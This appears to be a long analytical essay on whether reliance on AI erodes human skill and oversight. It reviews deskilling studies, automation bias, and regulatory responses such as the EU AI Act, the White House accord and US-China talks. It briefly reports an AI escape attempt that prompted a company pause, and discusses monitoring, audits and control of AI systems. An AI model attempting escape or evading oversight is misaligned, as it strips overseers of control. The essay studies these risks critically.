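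Anthropic still delayed training nine months later, so a company can pause without having promised to. But a promise would have been more useful to rivals, who need to know in advance whether others will pause.

Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. President Trump was sceptical even of slowing it down, and said in late September that the United States would not do so. The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, adds that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so it could receive fewer orders if they trained fewer new models.

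Competition law is another obstacle to slowing down, because the authorities might treat rival companies that agreed to do it together as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. The concern is reasonable, since each new generation of models costs far more than the last and a joint slowdown could save the companies a great deal of money. A law requiring all of them to slow down would avoid the problem.

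It is hard to tell how much restraint costs a company. Anthropic's shares rose by 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay, according to UA.News. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

Competition may also spread good practices. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages its rivals to do so. If Anthropic's own standards are too low, as thezvi believes, persuading rivals to copy them does not justify encouraging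 them to race.

### Why slow harms are a harder test

The pauses of 2026 show that AI companies can give up weeks of progress while competing intensely. They are much weaker evidence that anyone would act against failures that develop slowly. OpenAI paused in response to particular events, such as a break-in and an escape attempt. Anthropic paused without an incident, but over dangers its engineers could describe and work on, such as the theft of its models. Neither company said it was pausing because customers were losing their skills or had stopped checking AI systems' decisions.

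The pauses also affected only the companies that develop AI. In the corporate argument about enfeeblement, most of those who hand over decisions are these companies' customers, who could keep doing so with existing models. Anthropic itself released new versions of two models on 9 November, the month it had planned to start training the next one.

An incident gives competitors a reason to slow down at the same time, which makes it easier for each to trust that the others will. A gradual failure might never give them that reason, so a company that suspected its customers were becoming too dependent on its product would probably have to act alone, and would lose sales from customers who were happy with it.

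## Does reliance on AI wear down human skill and oversight?

Before deciding whether to act alone, a company would need to know whether its customers are losing their skills. The claim that AI leads to enfeeblement has four steps, and researchers can test each separately.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People rely on AI | Records of what people hand over, and whether they still manage without AI |
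| Their unaided skill falls | Tests without AI that compare people who have used it with similar people who haven't |
| They oversee AI less well | Tests of how many AI errors people catch at a normal workload |
| Society can't recover the skill | Attempts to retrain people, and to train newcomers, after long reliance on AI |

Evidence that people rely on a tool doesn't establish that they have lost the skill it replaces, and evidence that they have lost the skill doesn't establish that it would be hard to regain. Someone can use satellite navigation every day and still be able to read a map, and someone who has forgotten how might relearn it in an afternoon.

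### How far people rely on AI

Some people use AI even when told not to. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked one group of programmers to work without it. In the first pilot study, 35 per cent of that group used AI anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite stricter instructions. But these were online workers who may have wanted to finish quickly, so the results show that AI is tempting, not that they couldn't manage without it.

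*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs of deeper reliance. Two of the researchers had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used AI models to rate each conversation for signs that it could give the user false beliefs, or that the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

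Moderate or severe cases were much more common in some areas of life, occurring in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages for them, appeared to send these almost unchanged, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation, so a developer that trains its models on user ratings could unintentionally encourage this kind of reliance.

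The study can't show how much people depend on AI for practical skills, because it filtered out purely technical uses. A programmer who had Claude write all her code would not have counted as reliant. The enfeeblement argument is largely about this kind of work, so low rates of severe cases are only weak evidence against it.

### Skills people already have

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without AI in the three months after.

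Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. If AI caused the whole difference, about 39 patients in the second group had adenomas that the doctors would previously have found. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, said the result surprised him and that over-reliance might be part of the explanation, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

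The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that AI reduces doctors' unaided skill. It also notes that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have changed for other reasons. Nobody had randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI throughout, which would have helped to rule out these explanations.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent,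 but the increase could easily have been due to chance.

A real loss of 3 or 4 percentage points would fit both results, although the studies counted different growths. Given the statistical uncertainty, the change among the experienced Norwegian doctors could be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. The Polish estimate is consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

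A Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection held steady over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues were more cautious because doctors may improve with experience over that time, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

### Skills people are still learning

The evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place is stronger, because several of the studies on this were randomised. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised maths with a chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without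 help.

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the book group in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam. The book group averaged only 32 per cent in the exam, so the gap was about 5 percentage points. Students with the hint-giving version did 127 per cent better than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average than those without one on a 27-point quiz afterwards. They didn't finish significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

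How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | Programmers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% |

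These groups are very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn anyway.

In a larger study, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. They removed the assistant without warning after 10 to 15 minutes. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, the AI group then solved 71 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 77 per cent for the control group.

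People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But people who had access to the assistant and said they hadn't used it solved 89 per cent, far more than the control group, which had no access. Having access to an assistant without using it can't improve anyone's fractions, so these people were probably more able or more motivated. The same may be true of the people who asked for hints. The Turkish experiment is better evidence that hints protect learning, because its students didn't choose which chatbot they got.

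The evidence that people give up more easily after using AI is mixed. In the first experiment on fractions, the AI group skipped 20 per cent of the final problems and the control group 11 per cent. In the second, the AI group skipped 10 per cent and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Studies that follow learners for years are rare. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested more AI use improved more slowly, but only among those with no link to two elite programming contests. Among newer users who reached one of the contests, those who shifted further towards AI-style practice had better results when AI was not allowed. The best learners may be using AI to practise more while others use it to practise less, but the study is observational,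 so it can't show that AI caused either result.

### Catching AI errors

Weaker skills matter more if people are supposed to correct the AI. People may also fail to correct it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

The Turkish experiment contains some evidence of this. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked the ordinary chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Their estimates imply that students with this chatbot scored about 36 percentage points higher than the book group on problems it always got right, and about 9 points lower on problems where it always made a logical error. Many students apparently failed to notice the errors, although some may have lost time on bad explanations. Students are also less able than experts to check the chatbot's answers, since they are still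 learning the subject.

The programmers' quiz is relevant to oversight because the biggest gap was in debugging, which means finding and explaining faults in code. Shen and Tamkin thought practice was the likely reason. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the task and had to fix them, while those with AI ran into one. A company that uses AI to write its code could be training fewer people who can tell when that code is wrong. This evidence is indirect, because the quiz tested programmers on a new library and not on reviewing AI-written code at work.

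None of these experiments measured how human review changes as AI produces more work, but an invented example shows what a study of this should look for. Suppose a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each of 20 code changes a day. One of the 20 has a serious fault, and she catches 80 per cent of such faults, so she misses one every five days. Then AI increases the number of changes to 100 a day and halves the fault rate to 2.5 per cent. She now has 4 minutes for each change and catches only 40 per cent of the faults. She misses 1.5 a day, more than seven times as many, even though each change is less likely to be faulty.

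If AI instead reduced the fault rate to 0.2 per cent, the company would have one serious fault every five days even with no review, the same rate as when it started. Software can therefore become safer while oversight gets worse, provided AI becomes reliable fast enough. But a reviewer who almost never finds a fault has little reason to keep looking, and may be badly prepared for a rare one that could do enormous damage.

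### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without obvious harm. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if she has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars, because she can still get where she wants to go. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to understand the world, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

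A fall in unaided performance is not necessarily a step towards catastrophe. If AI found more growths than any doctor and was always available, patients would lose little when doctors got worse at finding them alone. In Poland, however, doctors were still examining hundreds of patients without AI, so any loss of skill affected those patients immediately.

The GPS example is also a fairly easy case, because a navigator can often see that GPS has sent her to the wrong place, and a ship's officer can learn to use the stars as a backup. Losing the ability to judge legal advice or the safety of a power station is riskier, because people need much of that same knowledge to notice the AI's mistakes.

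AI can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to study maths with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the difference between the two hint groups was not significant.

Some professionals say AI has extended what they can do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft. About 37 per cent of the answers described work that was previously beyond the developer's reach, and some developers said they had learned new skills. But people are not very good at judging whether AI has improved their abilities. In Turkey, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned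 less, and students who had used the hint-giving version wrongly thought they had done better.

The results from Turkey suggest that much of the harm to learning is avoidable, but they don't show that companies will avoid it. Microsoft (2025), in a review of research on AI in formal education, distinguishes the needs of teachers from those of industry, which first looked to these tools mainly for productivity. A school has a reason to choose a chatbot that withholds the answer, because it wants its students to learn, while an employer with a deadline usually wants the answer.

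### Whether lost skills come back

Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the loss in Poland might have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their unaided skill was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If skill returns when people stop relying on AI, the last step of the enfeeblement argument is doubtful.

But the Norwegian trial can't show that anyone recovered, because it didn't measure unaided skill during the period of AI use. AI made no significant difference to how many polyps the experienced doctors found, and some of them disliked the sound it made, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

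Aviation is a more hopeful example. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration responded to over-reliance on autopilot by recommending that pilots use it less. The agency could recognise the problem while plenty of pilots still knew how to fly.

A society could also rebuild a skill from a small number of experts. Suppose only two people still know how to run a power grid without AI, and each can train 10 others in two years, who then teach at the same rate. There would be 22 experts after two years, 242 after four and 2,662 after six. Average skill could therefore fall almost to zero without the loss being permanent. The loss is likely to be permanent only if nearly all the experts disappear, or if society can't survive long enough for others to learn.

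AI tutors could help people rebuild lost skills faster, and could even teach a skill that no living person had. They would be little help, though, if people needed the skill because the AI had failed or become untrustworthy.

Experiments on individuals show that people can learn less from an hour's work when AI gives them the answers, and they suggest that some experts may get worse within months. They leave most of the claim about civilisation untested, including whether the losses keep growing, whether they spread to everyone who could teach the skill, and whether people could reverse them.

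### Measuring skill over years

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the available data can't settle this question. Controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale. Companies have data on how millions of people use AI, but the data mostly show people using skills they already have. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

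The most useful study would follow the same people for years. Researchers could randomly assign trainees in several professions to work with AI all the time, most of the time or only after an initial period without it, and test them without AI every year. Repeated tests would show whether losses level off, which a single before-and-after comparison can't. If the Polish doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points once and then stayed at 22 per cent, hospitals could probably manage, but if it fell by another 6 points every three months, it would be below 5 per cent within a year.

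*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between shorter and longer interventions. This is mildly reassuring, but the result may not hold over a career, which is much longer than a university course.

Some of the trainees should also stop using AI for several months and then retrain, so researchers could measure how much skill returned and how long it took. Even a large loss of skill would be less worrying if people regained it in a tenth of the time they first took to learn it.

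To measure oversight, employers could plant known errors in AI output during ordinary work and count how many their staff caught. They would need to remove any errors the staff missed. Repeating this every year would show whether human review was getting worse. Employers would also need to vary the workload, to show whether the cause was weaker skills or too little time.

The important figures for judging enfeeblement across a society are how many people can still do an essential job without AI, how old they are, and how many newcomers they are training. A country could have excellent average test scores but only a dozen people able to restart its power grid. If most of them were about to retire and nobody was learning the job, that would be much better evidence of enfeeblement than a low score in a maths experiment.

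## Countermeasures proposed in 2023 and 2024, and what became of them

Most of the countermeasures that researchers proposed in 2023 and 2024 would have made AI developers more careful or given them less reason to hurry. Such measures help much less if people come to depend on AI because they like using it. Hardly any of the proposals would have directly maintained human skills. For example, a government that found only a dozen people able to restart its power grid could pay to train more.

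The proposals come mainly from three works. Hendrycks and colleagues ended their account of AI races with six suggestions, and Critch and Russell followed the production web story with several of their own. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which Russell and Krueger co-wrote, set out a broader plan and appeared in *Science* in May 2024.

| Proposal | How it is meant to help | What it mainly acts on |
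|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Every company has to meet the same standard | Pressure to race |
| International coordination | Countries can be careful without falling behind | Pressure to race |
| Public control of general-purpose AI | Countries run one project together instead of competing | Pressure to race |
| Human oversight of key decisions | People check decisions that nobody could reverse | Delegation |
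| An institution to watch automated companies | Someone notices harm that no single company causes | Delegation and accountability |
| Testing algorithms like food and drugs | Regulators examine products before and after sale | Accountability |
| Data documentation | Companies explain where their training data came from | Accountability |
| Audits, safety cases and liability | Developers have to show that their systems are safe, and pay if they are wrong | Accountability |
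| AI for cyberdefence | Attacks do less damage | None of these |

None of these proposals is aimed mainly at lost skill or leverage. AI for cyberdefence would help most in a scenario like Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", where attacks on power grids set off the collapse.

### Reducing the pressure to race

If every company has to test its systems, none can gain an advantage by skipping the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to make such rules before a catastrophe rather than after one, as with aviation rules, which people often describe as "written in blood". They also wanted regulators to have their own staff and several sources of expertise, so that they wouldn't depend on the companies they regulate.

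Regulation can also favour large companies. Compliance costs of $20 million a year, for example, would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20 per cent for one with $100 million. Bengio and colleagues would have reduced this problem by sparing small, predictable models and concentrating on the few most powerful ones.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024) also proposed laws that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could then support the same law. But people can become dependent on a mediocre system, so slow failure may not involve any such milestone. A government could use a different trigger. For example, it might require a bank to train more staff once its employees could no longer take over a fifth of its lending decisions from AI within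 a week.

The most ambitious proposal was public control of AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues thought might eventually be necessary. They suggested that countries develop advanced AI together, as they do particle physics research at CERN. *Taking control* (2023) similarly called for a secure international facility to do the most advanced research. A single project would have no competitors to race against, and its managers could spend years testing each generation of AI before starting on the next.

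The main objection to a CERN-like AI project is that it would concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a democratically accountable body to control any extremely dangerous AI, but accountability may be hard to maintain if governments stop needing their citizens. The comparison with CERN understates this difficulty because, unlike a particle accelerator, advanced AI could be used to run an economy or police a city. Giving each member country a veto would protect against one of them taking over, but a veto could also block an urgent safety measure.

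Public control would also do little to stop companies from handing their decisions to whatever models the project released, although a slower pace would give people more time to notice.

### Making developers answer for harm

Critch and Russell thought algorithms would eventually need oversight like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, which classifies and tests products and requires shops and pharmacies to keep readable records. They suggested describing each system in something like UML, a standard set of diagrams engineers use to show how software works and where people take part. Companies could also report their use of computing power, as they already do for money or controlled substances.

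Readable records would help auditors in a case like the production web. But algorithms are harder to test than drugs, because their effects can depend on how many people use them. A chatbot's suggestion to have lunch in Central Park is fine for one person, but if a million people get the same suggestion, the park becomes too crowded to enjoy. Critch and Russell therefore wanted AI systems to behave more cautiously as the number of copies grows.

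They also recognised that auditing companies one at a time would miss harm that arises from their combined behaviour. They proposed that one or more institutions monitor that behaviour worldwide and assess whether people could still shut down or redirect the "algorithmic economy", which is close to a direct test for slow failure. This monitoring would need a new discipline combining control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory, because no existing field has a way to predict what thousands of interacting automated companies will do.

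Critch and Russell did not settle who should see the results, but suggested the public, government agencies, an international charity or a professional body. Governments would probably resist, because a full report on the world's computing would reveal commercial and military secrets. If only one government could read it, that government would gain an enormous advantage.

Bengio and colleagues wanted each developer of the most advanced AI to produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its plans keep risk within acceptable limits. They put the burden of proof on the developer because tests can show that a system has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. Outside auditors would have access to a model from the start of its development. Developers would be liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including foreseeable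 harm from releasing a system whose behaviour they couldn't predict.

They also called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, citing an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

These measures would make AI systems safer, but in a slow failure the developers' customers make many of the important choices. A company could make an excellent safety case for a medical model, and a thousand hospitals could then rely on it until none of their doctors could work without it. Data documentation has the same limitation. It can show that a company trained its model on private or hateful material, but not how many decisions people have handed over to the model.

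### Human oversight gets relatively more expensive

Human oversight addresses delegation directly. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted people to stay involved in key decisions, because AI results are often reasonable but not highly reliable. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable AI in "key societal roles". Real oversight might also preserve some skill, since people who review decisions get practice in making them.

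Bengio and colleagues warned that competition might force companies, governments and militaries to cut back on "expensive human verification". They added that AI systems won't need to plot for influence if people freely hand it over.

The competitive pressure to skip checks can grow as AI improves. Suppose a law firm spends $100 on drafting a contract and $20 on having a second lawyer check it. Skipping the check reduces the total cost by 17 per cent. If AI brings the cost of drafting down to $1, skipping the check reduces the total from $21 to $1, or by 95 per cent. A rival that skips it can then charge a fraction of the price.

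A voluntary commitment to oversight is therefore likely to fail when companies most need it. Hendrycks and colleagues said that companies and governments should coordinate to maintain these standards under competitive pressure, but didn't explain how. A law could require this oversight from every firm in the country and from foreign firms that sell there, which would protect local firms without a treaty. But it would not protect them when they compete for customers abroad, or help an army facing an enemy that has automated.

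Even if a rule requires every company to have humans review AI decisions, the reviewers may approve everything without reading it. Kulveit and colleagues expected companies to have strong incentives to delegate whatever the letter or spirit of the law, and thought the temptation would grow with the value companies gave up by complying. Regulators would have to measure whether reviewers catch errors, not just check that a firm employs reviewers. For decisions made in a fraction of a second, regulators would have to either ban automation or accept that nobody will check the decisions.

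### People who choose AI freely

Even if a treaty ended the AI race and AI never improved again, people who let a chatbot manage their savings because it is convenient would have no reason to stop.

Critch and Russell came closest to covering such cases when they suggested that technology companies with many users should keep records of how they affect those users' well-being. These records might have exposed the email assistant in their story that made people distrust one another. They would be much less likely to reveal enfeeblement, because someone who can no longer manage without AI may be content. To detect that, companies would also have to record what users can still do by themselves.

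Forcing adults to manage their own savings is hard to justify, but governments have a better reason to protect skills that other people depend on, and doing so would sometimes be cheap. If 5,000 engineers earning $150,000 each spent a fifth of their time practising how to run the power grid without AI, this would cost $150 million a year. A national blackout could easily cost more. However, the practice would preserve only know-how, not bargaining power.

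### What the European Union can enforce

By late 2026 the European Union had the strongest powers over AI developers. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that since 2 August the European Commission had been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

Providers of general-purpose models already had to maintain technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). This is a version of the data documentation Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

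The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its new powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response.

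Three civil society organisations, joined by researchers including Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims.

These powers mainly cover companies that develop models. The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, lending, education, critical infrastructure and the courts. Those rules require human oversight, so they directly address delegation to AI, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Legal 500 attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

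A bank that adopts an AI lending system before December 2027 may escape the rules for even longer. In general, the rules will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. This saves companies the cost of replacing working systems, but it exempts the systems that people have depended on the longest.

### The White House accord

The United States chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page.

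Each company promised to monitor its models for hacking and for biological and chemical dangers, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would then assess both, and an independent committee of the board would review the findings. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

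The accord resembles the audits that Bengio and colleagues proposed, but each company hires its own auditor, and no regulator decides what the auditor may see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this part of the deal a giant loophole and asked who would audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance services, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but her question is a good one because an auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

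Even if the companies keep every promise, the accord will do little about slow failure, because it is meant to stop models from doing things their developers don't want. A model that behaves as its developers intend would pass all four checks even if its users forgot how to do their jobs.

The administration has relied on more than promises. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a new task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to them. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, which is a reasonable worry about any regulation that is expensive to comply with.

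### American states and Congress

States have gone further than the federal government. In 2025 California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, which both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 over the technology industry's objections. Colorado loosened its rules, replacing its 2024 law with one based mainly on giving notice. The privacy group EPIC said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

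Congress may decide how much of this survives. The proposed FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. The bill would also leave states free to regulate the companies and people who use AI. Most rules about delegation would apply to those users, so even the original version would have left states room to act on slow failure.

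The industry's main argument for a single national standard is cost. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said inconsistent requirements would be especially expensive for small businesses. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Slower adoption would give people more time to notice what they were losing, so a government worried about enfeeblement might not count all of that money as a benefit.

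Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argued that states can try different approaches and let Congress copy the best. He objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Slow failure is hard to assign under this division, because many of the decisions leading to a national or global catastrophe would be made locally, in schools and hospitals.

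The next Congress may be more willing to regulate. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their vote in November's elections. But they wrote that it was still unclear what the new Democratic majorities would do.

### Talks between the United States and China

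If countermeasures have to bind rivals too, the most important rivals are the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They also agreed on a direct channel to notify each other of serious incidents. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that they planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

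The incident channel could help prevent a flash war by letting a government quickly explain that an attack was an accident. It would work only if the other side's automated systems did not retaliate before someone read the message.

According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The reported agreement is broader than the earlier promise about nuclear launches, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included it.

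An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation counts as "involved" in the decision, even though that leaves little time to assess it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The two leaders' understanding is a useful sign that both see the danger, but neither can check whether the other is keeping to it.

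A wider agreement looks difficult. The EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and the open letter asked the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. But Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Does it cover slow failure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Very little, because they apply to developers |
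| EU rules for high-risk uses | Not until December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly, by requiring human oversight |
| State laws on the largest developers | Yes, within each state | Very little |
| White House accord | No | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No | Indirectly, by building trust between rivals |
| Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI | No, and it isn't in writing | Partly, for military decisions |

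### Remedies for lost leverage

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose leverage even if every AI system was safe, so they needed remedies beyond making AI safe. They suggested measuring human influence directly. Statisticians could report AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also track how much money AI systems spend without supervision, how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

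Such figures would be fairly cheap to collect and could give governments an early warning. They would also be easy to manipulate once anything depended on them, which is Christiano's problem of measurable proxies. If the government taxed decisions made by AI, companies would have managers sign off on those decisions, and the statistics would count them as human decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues also proposed keeping AI out of some roles. Governments could restrict AI systems from owning assets or taking part in certain markets, and could tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The aim is to keep institutions dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues accepted that this would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI. If only some countries adopted such limits, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues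 therefore expected the limits to be mostly stopgaps.

Limits on automation would probably last longest in institutions that don't compete with anyone. One country's courts don't compete with another's, and courts are a small part of the economy, so keeping human judges would be affordable. The same is true of legislatures and most police work. In these institutions, people's ability to refuse an order also protects everyone else. Such limits would be much harder to apply to exporters or armies.

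Drago and Laine preferred to spread AI widely, so that ordinary people could own it and use it to make their work more valuable. This would avoid the concentration of power that comes with public control, but it would make misuse harder to prevent, so Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to restrict access to the most dangerous systems. A government could pursue both aims by spreading ownership of AI companies while keeping the most dangerous models under tight control.

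Suppose AI companies in a country of 50 million people make $1 trillion a year in profit, and citizens own a fifth of the shares. If the companies pay out all their profit, each citizen receives $4,000 a year. If people can sell their shares, many of the poorest will probably sell when they need money, and ownership will become concentrated again. If they can't sell, someone has to manage the shares for them, and a single public fund holding a fifth of the AI industry would be very powerful. Letting citizens choose among many competing funds, and vote on how their fund uses its shares, would reduce that danger. The government could change the rules later, so citizens would need to establish these rights while it still depended on their work and taxes.
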